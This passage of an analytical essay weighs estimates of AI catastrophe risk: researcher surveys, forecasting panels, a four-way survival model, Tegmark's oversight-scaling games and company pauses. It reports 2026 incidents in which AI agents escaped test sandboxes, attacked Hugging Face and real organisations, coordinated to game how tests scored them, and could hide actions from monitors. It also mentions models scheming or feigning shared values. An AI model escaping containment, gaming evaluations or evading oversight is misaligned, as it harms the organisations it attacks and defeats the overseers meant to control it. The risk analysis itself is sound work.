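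The argument is weakest against measures that slow development, because a pause does not help AI become more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work. By the same reasoning, a slower pace gives safety research more time at each level of danger. Cappelen and colleagues say that people who accept their argument might ban some kinds of AI research. In a separate paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a ban among the ways humanity might survive.

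Tamlyn Hunt, a philosopher at the University of California, reached a similar conclusion in a Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. He thinks development should pause because imperfect safeguards give people an excuse to build ever more powerful systems. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told him that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the question is what counts as "good enough". Roman Yampolskiy thought that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%. Even on that gloomy estimate, if the alternative is extinction, the research would save 80 million lives on average. It would be worth doing unless it also made people much more willing to build the AI.

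### Did warnings change anything in 2026?

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Swoboda and colleagues observe that none did, and they doubt that companies that did not pause then will act responsibly when more is at stake.

Companies did pause some of their work in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from the isolated system meant to contain it. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

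OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its monitoring and resumed training on 1 October.

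These pauses are good evidence that companies respond to accidents, even ones that kill nobody. Aviation became safe through this kind of response, which supports Pinker and LeCun as long as the early accidents are small and reveal what is wrong. The pauses are weaker evidence that companies respond to forecasts, since the 2023 letter did not lead to a pause.

The repairs may also have been incomplete. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that assess AI safety, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified this.

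Cappelen and colleagues could compare the September repairs to the climber's chalk, because OpenAI made them and then resumed training its most advanced models. The comparison is fair if OpenAI would not have resumed training without the repairs. If it would have resumed anyway, the repairs made that training safer. The 11-day pause suggests that OpenAI never meant to stop for long, so it seems more likely that it would have resumed anyway.

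OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within the limits set for it in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Pinker would predict this, since engineers tested the system before handing it over and acted on the result even though that meant giving up a launch. However, withholding a model from customers protects people only from dangers that begin with its release, and the model that reached the internet in September did so while it was still inside the company.

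Governments have asked for less. On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a step away from a June order that set up voluntary government checks of new models before release.

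After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the AI accord would hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Public alarm has produced commitments that did not exist a few months earlier. But the accord sets no detailed standards for what the auditors must test, so a company could keep every promise in it without anyone deciding what test result would be bad enough to stop a model's training.

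## What do estimates and incidents say about the chance of an AI catastrophe?

About half of the AI researchers who answered one of the largest surveys on the subject gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Ten percent is a thousand times the limit below which Buffon thought people could ignore a danger. If these researchers are even roughly right, the probability is too large for the argument from improbability to apply to AI. But nobody can check such an estimate against a record of past cases, and well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

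### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, the group emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

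In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

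The doubling of the median may exaggerate the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, and barely half gave 10% or more, so the median would have been lower if a few more in every hundred had picked a smaller number. The question also covers more than extinction and sets no date, so an answer of 10% may imply a much lower yearly risk than a 10% chance within a decade.

The researchers who did not reply may be less worried than those who did, so the 10% median could be much too high. But even if they would all have said zero, the average across everyone AI Impacts invited would still be about 1.4%, more than a hundred times Buffon's limit.

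Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round because he thought many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that some of them required people to assume that machines will outperform humans at every task. Answers to such questions estimate only the chance of catastrophe if these machines are built, which is higher than the overall risk if they might never be. The main question does not include this assumption, but answers still vary with the wording. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

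The forecasts of progress depend even more on wording. The researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines will have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. These dates are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task could do every job. Since the researchers' answers to such similar questions were 56 years apart, they probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either.

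In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the results of a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers suggest that they are not concerned. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys are compatible despite seeming to conflict, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is happening now.

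Researchers also disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% favoured faster development over the next five years, 34% slower development and 29% the current pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work. Opinion may have shifted during 2026, or the results may differ because the surveys had different respondents or wording.

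Estimates of 10% are common. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to the AI Impacts question. These answers are not independent judgements, according to the paper, because the models probably repeat what they learned from text that includes the surveys. Some of the agreement among people may have the same cause, since they read about the surveys too.

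### Forecasters and their panels

In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), gives the tournament's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

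| Group | Lower quarter of estimates ends at | Median | Upper quarter begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for being persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, because experts in a subject often forecast it worse than trained forecasters do. But the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled fairly soon, and nobody has shown that their skill extends to forecasting extinction by 2100.

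The institute now runs panels of experts, forecasters and members of the public, and checks their shorter-range predictions as events unfold. *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg itself concluded that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably will not, but the odds are worryingly high.

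The panels' views on when powerful AI will arrive are easier to compare. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the two groups differ so little on timing, a large disagreement about extinction would have to come mostly from P(catastrophe | built).

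Some alarming estimates concern disasters much smaller than a global catastrophe. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome were a million deaths, about one in 8,000 people worldwide, or $100 billion in financial losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. A cyberattack could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone, so these answers are weak evidence about the chance of a global catastrophe. They are better evidence that experts expect precautions to reduce these risks.

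### Why experts disagree

Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from 99% (Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (Yann LeCun). Field looked for the beliefs behind this range in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) rather than giving a probability of catastrophe. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

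| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
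| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Since 42% and 77% add up to 119%, at least 19% must have agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes not caused by AGI, or may have believed that a researcher's job includes worrying about remote dangers.

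Field found two clusters of respondents, those who saw future AI as a tool that people can switch off and those who saw it as an agent that might resist. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", Russell's point that staying switched on helps a machine with almost any goal. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with such arguments.

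The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. When Field gave respondents a randomly chosen short passage to read, their opinions hardly changed. Most of the safety researchers surveyed came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so their answers may not be typical even of their own field.

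### Four ways to survive

An estimate is easier to examine if its author breaks it into parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start by asking how humanity might survive, and discuss four possibilities:

1. Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
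4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

If these are the only possibilities, humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. They calculate the chance of that by multiplying the four conditional probabilities of failure, as with Shermer's chain of events.

Their "destruction" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The table shows the results for five imaginary people. Each percentage in the middle columns is the chance that a possibility succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

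| Who is estimating | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue against being very confident in any of the four ways of avoiding catastrophe. A shortage of training data might hold AI back for decades, but they are considering a period of thousands of years. A ban would have to last and cover the whole world, even though every country would gain by breaking it. An AI might compete with people for resources or resist their attempts to control it. Oversight would have to be almost perfect, because small risks from many systems accumulate.

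They conclude that the chance of destruction is at least about 5%. To get it down to 5%, someone who is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will prevent extremely powerful AI must also be 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work otherwise, because 20% × 25% is 5%. To reach Price's benchmark of one in ten million, someone equally confident in all four reasons for survival would have to be more than 98% sure of each, even after learning that the earlier ones had failed. A sceptic can reply that one very strong reason is enough, since the other three would hardly matter if a technical obstacle were almost certain to last.

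The paper contains two small errors. For someone who gives each possibility a chance of between 5% and 25%, it puts the lowest risk of destruction at about 24%, but the correct figure is about 32% (0.75^4). It also says that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between their chances of destruction (65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist). Their chances of survival are 34.39% and 99.99%, so the optimist thinks survival is only about three times as likely.

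The 3,000-year timescale makes the percentages hard to compare with other estimates. Spread evenly over that period, the moderate optimist's 6.25% is about one in 46,000 a year. The risk would probably vary over time, but someone could accept the 6.25% and still think AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity this century.

Dung, one of several philosophers who replied, points out in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the method overestimates the danger if it leaves out a way to survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might restrain one another, even if none of them shared human goals. If the moderate optimist gave this a 50% chance of working after everything else had failed, the risk would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Dung therefore treats the method's result as an upper limit on the risk. Arguments that start from one particular way AI could destroy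 humanity give a lower limit, because they leave out the other ways.

In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a fifth possibility and agree in principle that their estimate is an upper limit. They doubt that they have overlooked much. If you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, they argue, you probably know most of the reasons a friend might not come to your party. But people have a lot of experience with parties and none with superintelligent machines. The estimate is also an upper limit only if the chances of success used in it are not too high. Someone who put the chance of alignment at 50% when it was really 5% would underestimate the danger, even with a complete list.

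Another critic, Rory Svarc, argues that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries often have them and rarely destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the damage their rivals could do deters countries, whereas people might be unable to threaten a far more powerful AI. They also cite tests in which AI models schemed or pretended to share their developers' values. Svarc's comparison is fair for AI that is roughly as powerful as people, but becomes weaker as AI grows more powerful than that.

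Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that the method reverses the usual starting point by assuming that AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it. In their response, Cappelen and colleagues also discuss her concern about dangers that build up slowly. People may never stop AI development if no single year of it seems dangerous enough to justify stopping, which is the same difficulty the 10,000 town councils had.

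### Tegmark's Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a very advanced AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which he wrote with three co-authors, offers a way to work towards this estimate. It models the last of the four possibilities as a contest between a guard and a stronger system.

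The guard and its opponent each have an Elo rating, as chess players do. A player rated D points below an opponent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), so a guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Tegmark and his colleagues had language models of different abilities play games such as debates, then calculated how quickly a guard's chance of success fell as the gap in general ability grew.

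People could use an AI they trust to guard a slightly stronger one, then use that one to guard the next. Suppose the final system is 400 points stronger than the first guard, but guards have a 600-point advantage in the task. With a single step, the guard is 200 points ahead and has a 76% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each guard is 400 points ahead and has a 91% chance, so both succeed 83% of the time. With four steps, each guard has about a 95% chance, but all four succeed only 80% of the time. Adding steps reduces the difference in strength between each guard and the AI it guards, but it also adds chances to fail, so beyond some number of steps the overall chance of success falls.

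The paper's estimated success rates for oversight at a gap of 400 points ranged from about 9% to 52%, depending on the game. Tegmark put the Compton constant above 90%. The model does not establish that the real-world figure is that high. A debate between language models may be a poor guide to controlling a superintelligent machine, and a failure of oversight leads to catastrophe only if the machine's goals are also dangerous. If the moderate optimist lowered the estimated chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 10% and changed nothing else, the risk of destruction would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%. Still, other researchers can repeat the games and dispute the results, which nobody could do with Compton's estimate of three in a million.

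### Feelings dressed up as numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use records of similar cases, as insurers do with drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine physics with the record of small impacts to estimate the risk from large asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of losing control of AI. Only the third, personal judgement, remains, and they call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

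They argue that a good record in other forecasts does not solve the problem. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under their assumptions, showing reliably that this forecaster was worse would take about a hundred million predictions by one common scoring rule and about a trillion by another. They conclude that nobody can detect such exaggeration from a forecaster's record.

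This conclusion is too strong, because most of the predictions in their example concern events that are not rare. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events that almost never happen. If those estimates were right, the chance that none of the events happened would be only about 5%, so we would probably detect the exaggeration after 300 questions. But we still would not know whether the same forecaster exaggerates the danger from AI, so the main point still holds.

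Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so uncertain forecasters may choose the higher end of their range. The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is reasonable, but the effect of the scoring rule is less clearly a bias. Someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right should say about 0.5%, the average of the two. That is 5,000 times the lower figure, but it is correct for the same reason that doubt about a safety study raises a tiny estimate.

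In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that people use words like "negligible" whether or not they give numbers, and that numbers at least make disagreements clear. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened.

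These numbers cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it gives one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman does not mention this inconsistency, but it supports her case, because nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had only said "negligible". Her other example is the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. However, forecasters could learn from troop movements and past wars, and they have much less evidence about extinction.

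Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the existential risk. Hickman asks by how much, and a reader who commented on their essay objected that uncertainty can support either side, an objection that also applies to Véliz. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom should have to justify the estimates behind the restriction. This is a strong argument against banning AI on the basis of a survey median. It is much weaker against measures that would be useful even if the risk were small, and Narayanan and Kapoor support policies of that kind themselves.

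Another reader raised a problem with the estimates in this debate. When someone says that the risk from AI is 1%, it is unclear whether they assume that people will try to prevent a catastrophe. Surveys can avoid this ambiguity by asking for separate estimates with and without precautions, as the study of 272 experts did.

People can also judge whether a risk is acceptable without estimating its probability. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a majority of national security experts said that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for continuing to pursue global leadership in AI. The survey had 111 respondents (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns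 about these risks. The answers show that the experts are uneasy, but not how likely they think a catastrophe is, since two people could both find the risk intolerable when one puts it at 0.1% and the other at 20%.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to insider.gr, the researchers running the test did not know this was happening. OpenAI later invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to game it.

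Other companies soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said that, beginning in April, three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an early version of OpenAI's Astra model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an older OpenAI model. The institute tested Astra with its safeguards against hacking switched off, so the public version may behave this way at a different rate. The more capable model exceeded its instructions more often in this test, but two models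 are too few to establish a trend.

In these incidents, AI systems took actions that their developers did not intend and that harmed real organisations, so accidents of this kind are no longer only hypothetical. The OpenAI and Anthropic models did this damage during tests, which complicates Steven Pinker's advice to test a system thoroughly before giving it control over anything.

It is much less clear whether the incidents make a global catastrophe more likely. A sceptic can point out that people had told the models to practise hacking and had failed to isolate them properly. A model that breaks into the wrong computer is far less capable than one that could overpower humanity. The damage was limited and investigators could study what went wrong, which is how aviation became safer.

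Others see the incidents as an early form of the danger Russell describes, in which a machine pursues its objective in ways nobody wanted. Hundreds of the Hugging Face agents worked together, apparently to do well on a test. Similar behaviour would be more dangerous in a system that ran something important. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit concerned with large-scale AI risks, says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are "handing over more and more power" to AI as it automates the economy.

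How much the incidents should raise an estimate depends on how much more likely they were if advanced AI will be uncontrollable than if it will be controllable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that it will be uncontrollable. If such incidents had an 80% chance of happening by now in that case and a 40% chance otherwise, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If careless testing made them equally likely either way, it should stay at 5%. Even with the 80% and 40% figures, an estimate of one in a million would rise only to about two in a million. The incidents are therefore weak evidence for any particular size of risk, and strong evidence only against the view that nothing like them could happen.

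### How developers rate the danger

AI companies publish ratings of what their models could do. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for hacking ability as a precaution. Seven months later, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical". In a June report, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

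A rating of this kind describes what a model can do, not the chance of a disaster. To estimate that chance, we would also need to know who can use the model, whether the safeguards work and what the model does without instructions. A company could rate a model as Critical and still think a global catastrophe extremely unlikely. It could also give a model a low rating because it missed a dangerous ability.

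Some people who work on the models are much blunter. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10%. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In videos published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high.

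Palisade admits that its speakers are not a representative sample. According to smartmania.cz, Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and members of safety teams are over-represented. One speaker, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. Her employer could gain from making its technology sound powerful, but it could also lose customers and invite regulation if the public believed the technology might kill everyone, so we cannot tell from her salary whether her warnings are too strong or too weak.
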